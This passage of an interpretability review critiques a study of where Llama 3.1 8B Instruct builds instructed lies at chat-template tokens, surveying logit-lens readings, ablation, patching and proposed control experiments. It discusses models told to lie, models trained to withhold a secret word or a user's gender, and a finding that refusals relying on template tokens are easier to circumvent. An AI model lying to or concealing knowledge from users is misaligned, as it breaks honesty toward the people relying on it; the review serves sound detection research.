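A proper count would start from a few hundred questions that the model answers correctly when asked to be honest and falsely when told to lie. For each template token and layer, it would record the ranks of the true answer, the false answer the model later gives, and similar false answers it doesn't give. The last group is needed to correct for chance. If the model is equally likely to pick any of four cities as its lie, an unrelated guess at one of the four will match the reply a quarter of the time. With 200 questions,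 the number Huan and colleagues used for their main ablations, a measured rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

Zahedi and colleagues made a similar count for honest answers. They asked Gemma 3 4B to reason step by step through 400 questions and kept the 258 it answered correctly. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first in any layer, at any token before the reasoning began. For every question they also tracked plausible wrong answers of the same kind, such as another capital, and scored whichever ranked highest. On questions requiring a single fact, the logit lens ranked the right answer first at some point in 89 percent of cases, and a wrong answer in at most 5 percent. That gap is good evidence that the lens detects the model's particular answer, not just the type of word the question requires.

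The control matters more on harder questions. For puzzles about arranging objects in order, a wrong answer ranked first before the reasoning in 16 to 20 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 percent for the answer the model eventually gave. Without the control, a reader could have mistaken that 5 to 7 percent for early signs of the solution. The study pools all tokens before the reasoning, so it doesn't show how often an answer was readable at the template tokens alone. It also includes no instructed lies.

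Even a complete count would not show whether the model uses what the lens shows. In the sentence about Dallas, the lens shows "Texas" at the word "Dallas" and again at the last token, "is". The researchers replaced the part of the vector that stood for one state with the part for another, and checked whether the model then named the other state's capital. At the city's name, the swap succeeded in 92 percent of 40 pairs of American cities when made at the best layer. At the last token, it succeeded in at most 8 percent at any layer. The model therefore works out the capital from the state represented at the city's name, not from the one at the last token.

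### Rhymes at a line break

Like a template token, a newline between two lines of verse has little meaning of its own. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku performs simple tasks, including writing rhyming couplets. The researchers decomposed the model's internal states into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. In one poem, features for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, were already active at the newline before that line.

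They also tested whether the features affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with the rhyme "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. At least in this model, a separator between lines can represent a word that the model will produce several tokens later, and that representation can shape the text in between.

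*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier study of Claude as qualitative and proposes simpler methods that can be applied to many models. It shows that steering (adding a chosen direction to a model's internal state) can change the model's rhyme or its answer to a question.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, then tested separately whether the rhyme can be read from the model's state at the newline and whether the model uses it there. They studied the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, at more than ten sizes in total. To test the first, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line from the state at the newline, and evaluated them on another 200. In the largest models, these probes did much better than probes at the first word of the second line. The final word came about eight tokens after the newline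 on average. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies, so the signal seems to depend on the need to rhyme.

In Gemma 3, the advantage of the newline grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. For Llama 3 models between 1B and 8B, however, the confidence intervals included zero. Huan and colleagues studied an 8B Llama model, so this result gives no reason to assume that a model of that size stores upcoming words at separators in general. A one-word factual answer is, though, a much easier case than a rhyme eight tokens away.

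In the second test, which used activation patching, Ma and Rui took the state at the newline from a couplet with one rhyme and put it into a run on a couplet with another. When they patched Gemma 3 27B at layer 33, it completed the couplet with the transplanted rhyme 63 percent of the time. That estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and its 95 percent interval runs from 48 to 78 percent. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer, despite the strong probe results. Those models still depended on the last word of the first line. According to Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues similarly found that most open models of up to 30B parameters relied on that word and not on the newline.

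Ma and Rui suggest that attention could make a rhyme readable at the newline even if the model never uses that information. If the newline attends strongly to the rhyme word, information about the rhyme will accumulate in its state. Later tokens can attend to the rhyme word itself instead of relying on this copy. Likewise, the double newline in a chat prompt can attend directly to "Australia" and to "tell a lie", so the false cities at the start-of-header marker could be a by-product of attention that contributes nothing to the reply.

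### Words that a model has learned to withhold

In the lying grid, the last layer replaces a city with a template token that contains no secret information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but must never say it. Neither the training conversations nor the prompts contained the secret word, so each model had to infer its word from the hints it was trained on.

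The logit lens often gave the secret word a high probability in the middle-to-late layers while the model was writing its hints. For the model whose word was "smile", the probability peaked around layers 30 to 37. The highest values often occurred at predictable tokens such as "a" and "the". Cywiński and colleagues relate this to research suggesting that such tokens carry a lot of information about their context. If so, template tokens are natural places to find similar content, since they are more predictable than any ordinary word. A simpler explanation may be that a noun like "smile" is a grammatical next token after "the". That explanation wouldn't extend to the start-of-header marker, where a city name is never a valid next token.

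To turn these readings into guesses, the researchers averaged each word's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply and excluded words that the reply contained. The highest-scoring word was the secret in 16.5 percent of attempts, and the secret was among the top five in 35 percent. With ten replies from each model, the top five included the secret at least once for 75 percent of the models. These rates are far better than chance and high enough to be useful to an investigator, but another language model that saw only the text of the hints guessed the word more often, in 54.5 percent of attempts.

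A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), includes a model that withholds the user's gender. When the user asks directly, the model declines to answer, but readings of its internal states point strongly to "female". The paper notes that these examples were chosen for clarity.

Both studies are evidence that the final output can leave out content that was prominent in earlier layers. Neither took its readings where Huan and colleagues did. Cywiński and colleagues took theirs from tokens of the reply, so their results don't show whether the secret word was already readable at the template tokens.

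### Emotional tone before the first word

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also took readings just before a reply, but of emotion concepts, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about characters who felt that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them one direction per emotion, which they could measure at any token.

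In the researchers' prompts, the word "Assistant" and a colon come directly before the reply, so the colon is the last prompt position. They wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those a sensible reply would express. In one, a user is untroubled by weeks of sharp chest pains, and the model replies with concern. They compared the readings at the punctuation that ends the user's message, at the colon, and across the first 20 tokens of the reply. The readings in the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the user's punctuation. The correlation between the punctuation and the colon was only 0.11, so the readings at the colon did not just reflect the user's mood.

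Another prompt had two versions that differed only in the dose. The user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol or a dangerous 8,000, and asks for help getting more. In the late layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher with the larger dose, and the difference peaked at the tokens just before the reply.

Eight messages are a small sample, and the model predicts its first word from the colon, so some trace of the reply has to be there. The colon corresponds to the double newline in Llama's template, where Huan and colleagues read "Melbourne", not to the start-of-header marker. The emotion readings still add to the evidence from a one-word answer, because they predict the tone of 20 tokens and not only the choice of the first.

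The emotion directions may also help explain why "Canberra" gives way to false cities after the question mark. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these directions are local, mostly reflecting the user's emotions at the user's tokens and the assistant's emotions at the assistant's tokens. If factual content behaves the same way, the network could favour the true answer as a continuation of the user's message and a false one once the assistant's turn is due. An experimenter could test this by instructing the model to write the user's next line as a lie and its own as the truth, then checking whether the two answers swap positions.

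## Tests of whether the template tokens help to produce the answer

Huan and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct depends on the template tokens by disabling parts of the model at these tokens and checking whether it could still lie. Some of these changes made the model answer truthfully despite being told to lie. They conclude that the template tokens are a "computational scratchpad" that the model uses specifically for lying. Their experiments are fairly good evidence that the lies depend on these tokens, but much weaker evidence that honest answers don't.

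### Ablation, blocking and patching

Zero ablation switches off a component by replacing its output with zeros. If an experimenter ablates the MLP block at one token, the layer adds only the attention block's output to that token's vector. The rest of the network runs as usual, but it uses the altered vector, both at that token and at any later token that attends to it.

Attention blocking cuts a single connection. For each pair of tokens, an attention head calculates a score s_ij, which reflects how relevant token j is to token i, and converts the scores into weights:

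w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum over all tokens k up to i of exp(s_ik))

An experimenter can stop the start-of-header marker from attending to "Australia" by replacing the attention score for that pair with a very large negative number. The pair's attention weight falls to practically zero, and the head's other weights grow so that the total is still one. The marker might still receive the information indirectly, for example from the question mark, if that token has already attended to "Australia".

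Activation patching instead inserts a real activation from another prompt. For example, an experimenter could take the vector at the end-of-turn marker after layer 10 in an honest run and put it in the same place in the lying run. If the model now answers "Canberra", the vector carried something that differs between the two runs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out that replacing a whole vector doesn't show which part of it mattered. The study also inserts random vectors of the same magnitude to check whether the disturbance alone causes the effect.

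### What the interventions did to the lies

Huan and colleagues used zero ablation and attention blocking, but not patching. They averaged each result over 200 prompts that told the model to answer simple factual questions with a lie. In most tests they altered five consecutive layers at a time and moved this window up through the network. The template tokens in these tests are the four before the double newline.

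| Intervention | Layers altered at once | Layers where it damaged lying most |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the MLP outputs at the template tokens | five | 1 to 15, with the largest drop near 2 |
| Block the template tokens' attention to the subject, such as "Australia" | five | around 10 |
| Block their attention to the instruction, such as "lie" or "deceive" | five | around 11 to 12 |
| Zero all attention output at the last prompt position | one | around 13 |

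(They number the layers from 0 to 31.)

A language model judge scored each reply 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a less convincing one, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth. The "liar score" is the average of these scores. A low average doesn't necessarily mean that the tested model started telling the truth. An average of 3 could mean that every reply was gibberish, or that there was one convincing lie for every two true answers. The researchers checked some replies by hand and found mostly scores of 0 or 9 at the layers they highlight. For the MLP ablation, they separately confirmed that the model often switched to the truth.

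That switch is the most informative result. The model often answered the question correctly, as if the prompt had not contained the instruction to lie, even though removing the 20 MLP outputs in each window (four tokens in five layers) could easily have made it produce nonsense. Something that happens at the template tokens therefore seems to help the model act on that instruction.

The large drop near layer 2 may occur simply because a window centred there covers the first five layers, where the network is still identifying each token. An experiment with Qwen3-VL 8B, a chat model that also accepts images, shows how much the first MLP block can matter for this. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed the model a row of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and asked for the letter inside one of the shapes. They then replaced the first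 MLP block's output at the word for that shape with its output from a run that asked about a different shape. The model gave the letter inside the other shape in 98.3 percent of cases. Replacing any other MLP block's output had this effect in at most 6.1 percent of cases.

If zeroing the first layers makes the assistant header unrecognisable, Llama may treat its reply as ordinary text that follows a question. The most likely continuation would then be the correct answer, so the model would answer truthfully even if it had never constructed the lie at the template tokens. This explanation fits a detail from the honest runs, where the same ablation near layer 2 made the model phrase its true answer differently and the automatic scoring failed to recognise it. If the new phrasing was a full sentence, the model had also stopped following the instruction to answer in one word. The effects around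 layers 10 to 15 are harder to explain this way, because the network should have identified the tokens well before then.

The attention results suggest that the template tokens take in information from the subject first and then from the instruction. This order is uncertain because the windows centred on layers 10 and 11 cover layers 8 to 12 and 9 to 13, so they share four of their five layers. Huan and colleagues report that blocking the template tokens' attention to either the subject or the instruction disrupted lying, but not what the model answered instead. If the model builds the lie at the template tokens, it should still lie when they can't read the subject, but perhaps about the wrong country. If it answered "Canberra", it must have obtained the subject from somewhere else.

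The researchers infer too much from the test at the last prompt position. They write that this position gets information from the template tokens mainly around layer 13. But in Llama they zeroed all of the attention output at this position, which also removes any information it gets directly from the question or the instruction. The result shows that attention at this position matters around layer 13, but not which tokens the information comes from. On their project page, they note that a low point at layer 0 isn't specific to lying.

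The step from the template tokens to the last position has direct support in the replication on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but only indirect support in Llama. In Qwen, the researchers blocked only the last position's attention to the template tokens, again in windows of five layers. They report a similar structure to Llama's, but the layers important for lying come later, from 13 to 23. (The caption to these results gives the range as 10 to 20.)

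### Zero is not a neutral value

According to *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), replacing a neuron's activation with zero can cause side effects unrelated to the behaviour under study, because it adds a signal unlike those the network normally processes. The study instead sets each neuron to its average activation on harmless requests, then compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons.

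The size of the problem is easy to calculate for a single activation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare a component's activation on two matched prompts. If m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the second minus the first, then any replacement value v corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m - v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was on the first prompt, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and a dose of -1 gives the activation from the second prompt. Suppose an activation is 10 when the model lies and 6 when it is honest. The midpoint is 8 and Δ is -4, so setting the activation to zero is a dose of -4, which pushes it far past its honest value. An ablation could therefore make a model truthful by exaggerating the honest signal, even if the component makes little difference in normal operation.

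A study of mathematical reasoning shows that zeroing can be badly misleading. When a model processes a prompt, it caches two vectors per token at each layer for attention to use. The key helps to determine the attention score, and the value is the content that an attention head copies. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) overwrote this cache from a chosen layer upward, either with zeros or with the cache from a neutral prompt, which kept the chat template but filled the user's message with the letter "a".

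Qwen3 4B solved 90 percent of 100 school-level maths problems without any change. It solved 1 percent with zeros from layer 27 of 36 upward, 48 percent with zeros from layer 30 upward, and 88 percent with the neutral filler from layer 30 upward. From layer 30, the model could therefore do almost as well with meaningless content, as long as the replacement looked like a normal prompt. The results with zeros alone would have suggested that it still needed the content of the problem at that layer. One reason zeros did more harm than the filler may be that a key of zeros gives an attention score of zero, not a very low one, so heads would still assign weight to these tokens but get nothing back from them.

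The filler also did better than zeros when the researchers overwrote the cache from layer 27 only after the model had written part of its solution. Accuracy reached 87 percent after 25 tokens with the filler, but only after about 170 with zeros. The filler beat zeros in Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B Instruct too.

These results don't measure what the template tokens do. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues replaced the whole prompt, not only its template tokens, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the role markers, the length, the positions or particular template tokens made the difference. They also made the change after the model had processed the intact prompt and chosen its first token, which is the token that the one-word answers of Huan and colleagues depend on. Zeroing a block's output is also a milder change than zeroing everything stored for a token. Even so, the results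 are a good reason to repeat the ablations on lies with a neutral replacement.

Such a replacement is easy to make for template tokens, because they are the same in every prompt. An experimenter can average their states over many prompts, which keeps what is typical of the token and removes most of what is specific to the question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, did this with Qwen-Image, a system that generates pictures from text. Qwen-Image first passes the user's request through a chat model, whose output includes vectors for five template tokens at the end. The researchers averaged these vectors over 100 requests and used the averages in place of the real vectors for 40 other requests. The pictures hardly changed, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals.

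### Why the visible cities can't be what the model reads at layer 13

Huan and colleagues treat the false cities in the logit-lens readings and the ablation results as evidence of one process, in which the model rehearses a lie at the template tokens and then passes it on. But the two sets of results involve different layers. According to their appendix, the false cities rank first at the start-of-header marker in late layers. The most important reading at the last prompt position happens around layer 13.

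Attention in layer 13 can use only what earlier tokens contained after layer 12, so the last position can't be picking up a city that first becomes readable in a late layer. If both of Huan and colleagues' findings are correct, the ablations disrupted information other than the city that becomes readable in the late layers.

Two possibilities would weaken this conclusion. The false city could already be present at layer 12 in a form that the logit lens can't decode. The late lens reading might then be a trace of the information that mattered, but it wouldn't be evidence that a city had been present earlier. Alternatively, the last position might read the city in the late layers, a little in each. Zeroing one layer at a time, as the researchers did in Llama, could miss this because the other layers would compensate. In Qwen, where they used wider windows, the important layers run up to 23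 of 28, which is more compatible with the last position reading the city late. But there are no published lens readings for Qwen to compare with this result.

The argument also depends on the layer at which each city first becomes readable. The main text refers to "intermediate and late layers" without giving numbers, so a few cities might be readable early enough. Listing the earliest layer at which each city ranks first at each template token would settle this.

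Around layer 13, the last position may read not a city but the subject and the instruction, or a combination of the two, from the template tokens. Later layers would then choose the city. This would fit the attention results, in which the template tokens read the subject and the instruction shortly before layer 13. Ablating MLP blocks up to layer 15 suggests that some relevant processing at these tokens continues a little longer, so the last position may read from them more than once.

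Qwen3-VL works in a similar way when it looks up a letter in a picture. At the word that names a shape, 16 attention heads in layers 15 to 21 identify the panel containing that shape. Gandikota and colleagues replaced the content these heads copy with content from a different picture, but kept the attention weights from the original. The reply stayed the same in 95.4 percent of cases, so the heads seem to pass on the panel's location and not the letter in it. The model reads the letter later, at the last prompt position, so an earlier token can be necessary for an answer without containing it.

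### Removing 12 of 1,024 attention heads

Huan and colleagues also disabled single attention heads. In Llama, they tested the 64 heads in layers 13 and 15, averaging over 50 prompts. Only a few heads made much difference to lying, including head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15. In Qwen2.5 7B, they zeroed heads only at the last prompt position. Three of the 84 heads they tested stood out, one each in layers 11, 13 and 15.

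They then looked for a small set of heads, anywhere in Llama, whose removal would stop the model from lying. Testing every possible set of 12 would take about 10^27 trials, so they used a greedy search, which takes about 12,000. They found the single head whose removal reduced lying the most, kept it removed, and searched for each further head in the same way. They used only questions that the model nearly always answers correctly when asked plainly and falsely when told to lie. With 12 heads removed, the model gave false answers about as rarely when told to lie as it does when asked plainly.

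The effect extended to longer replies. When asked to make up an answer to "Who is Jeff Bezos?", the unaltered model described a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads removed, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

The lies depend on strikingly few heads, but this result is weak evidence about the template tokens because the procedure, as described, doesn't limit the removal of each head's output to those tokens. Some of the 12 heads may pass on information from the words "tell a lie", so disabling them would make the model behave as if the instruction weren't there. One could test whether the heads are specific to lying by checking if the model still follows other instructions without them, such as to answer in French. The researchers tested general knowledge after steering, their other method for making the model more honest, but they report no such test after removing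 heads.

A search that picks the best of about a thousand heads 12 times also tends to fit quirks of the questions it uses. Huan and colleagues report neither a separate set of test questions for the 12 heads nor a comparison with 12 random ones. Gandikota and colleagues used both. They ranked heads on 200 pairs of prompts, used another 100 to decide how many heads to patch, and measured the effect on 500 more. Patching their 16 selected heads at the word for the shape redirected the answer to the intended panel in 85.9 percent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 percent for random heads from the same layers.

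### Is this use unique to lying?

To test whether the template tokens have the same function in honest answers, Huan and colleagues told the model to be truthful and repeated the MLP ablation. They also zeroed the attention output at the template tokens, again in windows of five layers. Neither intervention had much effect on honest answers, apart from the change in phrasing near layer 2. They conclude that using the template tokens as a scratchpad is "unique to lying".

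The difference between the two conditions looks real, at least for the MLP blocks, where the intervention was the same in both. But the researchers don't report results for honest answers from the tests at the last prompt position, so it's unknown whether honest answers also depend on what that position reads around layer 13. The comparison with honest answers also covers only Llama.

An honest answer could stay the same after the ablation even if the template tokens normally contribute to it, because the double newline can also attend directly to the words of the question.

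Qwen3-VL has this kind of backup. Gandikota and colleagues identified 32 heads that read the letter from the picture at the last prompt position. When they blocked these heads' attention to the picture, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2 percent of cases. This test alone could have made the heads seem unimportant, because the model had also read the letter from the picture at the tokens between the word for the shape and the last position. When the researchers blocked that route too, only 2.6 percent of the answers were still right.

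This backup came from a stretch of the prompt that includes the template tokens, the question mark and the word "Answer", but the experiment doesn't show which of these tokens mattered. Still, it shows that tokens between a question and its reply can carry an honest answer even if blocking one route makes hardly any difference.

The same study shows why testing tokens one at a time can mislead. Patching any single token between the word for the shape and the last position, at any layer, never changed the answer, even though the information about the panel has to get from one to the other. When the heads that carry this information could read patched content from the shape word alone, the answer changed as intended in 47.3 percent of cases. The rate was 9.9 percent for the question mark alone and at most 0.2 percent for any other single token, but 87.5 percent when the heads could read patched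 content from all earlier tokens at once. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the state is spread over several tokens. Huan and colleagues were therefore right to ablate four template tokens together, but the relevant set may be larger for honest answers.

Other components can also hide the effect of an ablation. Researchers call this self-repair because the rest of the network seems to compensate for the missing part. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the compensation comes from components that already oppose that part in the unaltered model. Removing the part also removes their opposition to it, so the net loss is smaller than expected. They studied four chat models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Of 81 directions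 in later layers that these neurons could affect, 52 worked against them and 16 worked with them. If honest answers have more opposition of this kind than lies do, the same ablation will appear to damage honest answers less.

The honest answer may also just have a larger lead over its rivals. In an invented example, "Canberra" leads the next city by 8 logit points in the honest run, while "Sydney" leads by only 2 in the lying run. An ablation that lowers the leading city's logit by 3 points in each run would change the lie but not the honest answer, even though it did the same damage to both. Comparing the logits before and after the ablation would reveal this equal damage, which can't be seen from the final replies alone.

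The biggest gap is the lack of an honest task with an instruction as demanding as the one to lie. A model told to lie has to recall a fact, as it would for a plain question, but also reject the obvious answer and choose another of the right type. Huan and colleagues' comparison therefore can't separate lying from following an extra instruction. The request for an Australian city that isn't the capital would be a useful control here too, as would any other honest task that requires the model to set aside its first answer, such as describing a scene from someone else's position. If ablating the template tokens made the model reply "Canberra" when asked for a city that isn't the capital, the tokens would be helping it to follow instructions, whether or not the result is false.

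Template tokens seem to matter in other tasks too. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) concludes that many chat models, when deciding whether to refuse a harmful request, rely too much on information gathered at the template between the request and the reply, which makes their refusals easier to circumvent. Refusing, like lying, requires the model to withhold the answer it would otherwise give. Li and colleagues found that while Qwen-Image generates a picture, its template tokens pick up the object's identity from the emerging image and help to maintain it in later layers. The parallel with language models is loose, since text and image tokens in Qwen-Image can attend to each other in both directions.

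Ordinary text can also serve as a template. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave models four solved classification examples, formatted with words such as "Article:" and "Answer:", followed by a new item. They controlled which tokens in the examples the new item could attend to. Without the examples, Llama 2 7B had an average accuracy of 36.0 percent on six tasks. Accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points when the new item could attend to the examples' labels and content words, and by 31.3 points when it could attend to the labels and template words. Further experiments indicated that the template words had collected information from the content words. The model thus relied on formatting with little meaning of its own, though not on chat markers, in tasks that involve no deception.

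The ablations suggest that in Llama 3.1 8B, these instructed lies are more sensitive to damage at the template tokens than plain honest answers are, but it seems unlikely that template tokens contribute only to lies.

### A decisive test

A better experiment would identify what the template tokens carry, as well as whether damaging them changes the reply. Gandikota and colleagues chose their pictures and questions so that each kind of information a patch could transfer would lead to a different letter. The same idea works for lies. One prompt would tell the model to lie about the capital of Australia, to which it replies "Sydney". Another prompt of the same length would tell it to be truthful about the capital of Japan. The experimenter would then copy the states of the template tokens in every layer from the Japan prompt into the Australia prompt and leave everything else unchanged.

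| Reply after the patch | What it would suggest about the template tokens |
|---|---|
| Sydney | They carry nothing the reply depends on, or the model can get it elsewhere |
| Canberra | They carry the choice between lying and honesty |
| Osaka, or another false capital of Japan | They carry the country |
| Tokyo | They carry both, or a finished answer |

Both prompts could list the same lettered cities in a different order and ask for a letter, which would separate the two explanations for "Tokyo". If Tokyo is B in the Japanese prompt and D in the Australian one, a reply of B would mean that the template tokens had transferred a finished answer, while D would mean that the model still had to turn the information into a letter. Patching only the layers up to 12, and then only those above it, would test whether the cities visible in the late layers have any effect.

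A separate test is needed to check for backup routes. The experimenter would block the last position's attention to everything except the template tokens, itself and the first token, on which heads tend to place surplus attention. The last position could then get information about the question only through the template tokens. If only lies use these tokens, the model should still produce the lies but not the honest answers. If it still produces both, the template tokens carry enough information for honest answers too, and the original ablations missed this because the last position could also attend directly to the question.

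Both tests should cover plain honest answers, instructed lies and truthful answers about cities that aren't capitals. The experimenter should choose the layers using one set of questions, then measure the effects on at least 200 others, recording changes in both the logits and the replies. Averaged template states would be the neutral baseline. Patching four other prompt tokens would show how much a change of this size affects the output elsewhere in the prompt. The claim that the model uses the template tokens this way only when lying would be supported if patching them changed the lies but not the answers about non-capital cities, and if honest answers failed when the model could access the question only through the template tokens.

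## Where the instruction takes effect and what instruction tuning adds

When Huan and colleagues cut the template tokens off from words such as "lie" and "deceive", this impaired lying most around layers 11 to 12. That depth may be specific to lying, or it may be where Llama 3.1 8B passes on any instruction. Experiments with ordinary instructions, such as which item to pick from a list, help distinguish these possibilities. It also matters how much of this processing a model learns during instruction tuning. A base model has no chat template, so it is unlikely to do anything useful at template tokens.

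### Swapping the instruction partway through the network

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a keyword. In one task, both prompts list "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one asks for the value of "glyph" and the other for the value of "fruit". In another task, two people suggest different destinations, and the model has to name the person who suggested a given one. A third task asks for the first or last letter of a word. Everything the model needs is in the prompt, so the tasks don't test its memory for facts.

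They ran the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two smaller Llama chat models. At one layer at a time, they patched the residual stream from one prompt into the run on its partner, either at the keyword or at the last prompt position. As a control, they also patched tokens from the list, which is the same in both prompts. The flip rate is the share of items for which the patch produces the partner's answer:

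flip rate(l) = (items that switch to the partner's answer after a patch at layer l) / (all items)

To find what they call the onset layer, they fitted a single step to each flip-rate curve. For every possible split of the layers into an earlier and a later group, with at least two layers in each, they calculated the two groups' mean flip rates. They kept the split k with the smallest total squared error:

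error(k) = sum over l ≤ k of (flip rate(l) - early mean)² + sum over l > k of (flip rate(l) - late mean)²

Layer k is the onset. This procedure returns a layer even if the curve declines gradually, so the shape of the curve matters as well.

In all three tasks and all three models, patching the keyword often changed the answer in layers up to the onset and rarely in later ones. Patching the control tokens never changed it. The onset varied by task and model, and the paper shows it only on graphs, so it is hard to compare closely with layers 11 to 12. Two-step tasks, such as looking up a colour and giving its first letter, had their onset at about the same depth as one-step tasks.

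Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. A safer interpretation is that later tokens no longer depend on the keyword after this point. The model could have started on the task earlier, at the keyword. Since the list comes first, attention at "glyph" could copy "sigma" from it in an early layer, and a patch would then transfer a finished answer. A patch that transferred only the field name would produce the same flip rate. Giving the two prompts different lists would distinguish these cases.

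In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the last prompt position had almost no effect before the onset and began to change answers only a few layers after it. In those layers, neither the keyword nor the last position determined the answer alone, so tokens between them must have held some of the relevant information. Those tokens include the words "Final answer only: one word" and, if the prompts were in chat format, the template tokens. This fits what Huan and colleagues found for lies, where the template tokens read the instruction shortly before the last position's most important reading at layer 13. But Pola and Balasubramanian didn't patch the tokens in between.

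They also report that the flip rate peaked lower at the last position than at the keyword, and conclude that the last position has a weaker influence. That is hard to reconcile with the network's design, because after the last layer, the vector at this position completely determines the first word of the reply. Replacing it there should change nearly every answer. The lower peak probably reflects how they patched the vectors or scored the answers.

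The handover of an instruction from its own words to later tokens is therefore not specific to lying. It could still happen at a different depth for lies, because the model has to retrieve a false capital from memory, and Pola and Balasubramanian note that factual recall might shift the onset.

### Reading a text and answering a question about it

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied whether an instruction changes how a model represents a text or only how it answers. The model answers yes or no in five tasks, judging whether a text is grammatical, contains a stereotype, is coherent, fits common knowledge about the world, or draws the right conclusion from a short story. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

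At each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the correct verdict from either the average vector over the text or the average over the reply. They compared prompts with the instruction before the text, after the text, or replaced by four solved examples.

| Measurement | At the text | At the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spread in probe accuracy across the three kinds of prompt | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
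| Correlation between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers | -0.15 | 0.62 |
| Change in probe accuracy with an unrelated instruction | -2 points | -10 points |

(The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The unrelated instruction asked how often the letter "a" occurs.)

When the text comes first, the causal mask prevents the instruction from affecting it. Probe accuracy at the text was almost the same when the instruction came first, so putting the instruction first adds little that a probe can use. In the lying grid, "Canberra" ranked first at the question mark despite the earlier instruction to lie, which fits this pattern.

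The measurements at the reply are harder to interpret. The vector for a reply token starts out as the vector for the word the model has just produced, so a probe can match the model's answer by detecting "yes" or "no". The probes at the reply agreed with the model's answers most often in the early layers, where the vector is still close to that starting point. The correlation of 0.62 may therefore come partly from comparing the model's answer with itself.

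To test causation, Waldis and colleagues blocked attention to the instruction. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points when they blocked it only for the tokens of the text, and by 58 points when they blocked it for all later tokens. The unaltered models were right about 66 percent of the time, so the larger drop left only about 8 percent of answers correct. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would get around half right, which means the models had mostly stopped answering in the required form. The instruction also contains the request to answer "yes" or "no", and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the loss of this cue from the loss of the task, so they treat the 58 points as an upper bound.

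The smaller drop of 4 points is more informative, but it is an average over tasks with very different results. Accuracy fell by 13 points on grammar and rose by 6 on the stories. At least for grammar, the model does better when it can use the instruction while it reads.

In one check, which resembles an instruction to lie, they told the models to answer "no" where "yes" was correct and vice versa. Accuracy was up to 20.9 points lower than under the normal rule, but the probes still recovered the correct verdict about as well as before. A model may therefore represent the correct verdict and still fail to reverse it when told to.

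"All later tokens" includes the template tokens and the last prompt position, which the study doesn't examine separately. Its results support the idea that instructions act mainly after the end of the text, but don't show at which tokens. Huan and colleagues tested the template tokens alone, but only for lies.

### A framing that only the tuned model acts on

Instruction tuning could teach a model to detect new things or to use what it already detects. Waldis and colleagues found that probes at the text were similarly accurate in base and tuned models, but probes at the reply were more accurate in tuned models. Tuned models also answer better, so the higher accuracy at the reply could again come from the probe detecting the answer itself.

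*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B in more detail. The researchers took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and described each event once sympathetically and once in condemning terms. They measured how strongly each model favoured "Yes" over "No" when judging whether the actions were justified. The sympathetic version raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by an average of 12.18 in the tuned model, but by only 0.04 in the base model, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet a linear probe could tell the two framings apart with 92 percent accuracy in the base model and 97 percent in the tuned one.

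The researchers then measured whether the internal difference between the framings points towards the answer. They calculated two directions at the last prompt position:

framing direction f_l = mean vector after layer l (sympathetic) - mean vector after layer l (condemning)

judgment direction j = W_U[Yes] - W_U[No]

Here W_U[Yes] is the part of the unembedding matrix that gives the score for "Yes". The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

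alignment(l) = (f_l · j) / (|f_l| × |j|)

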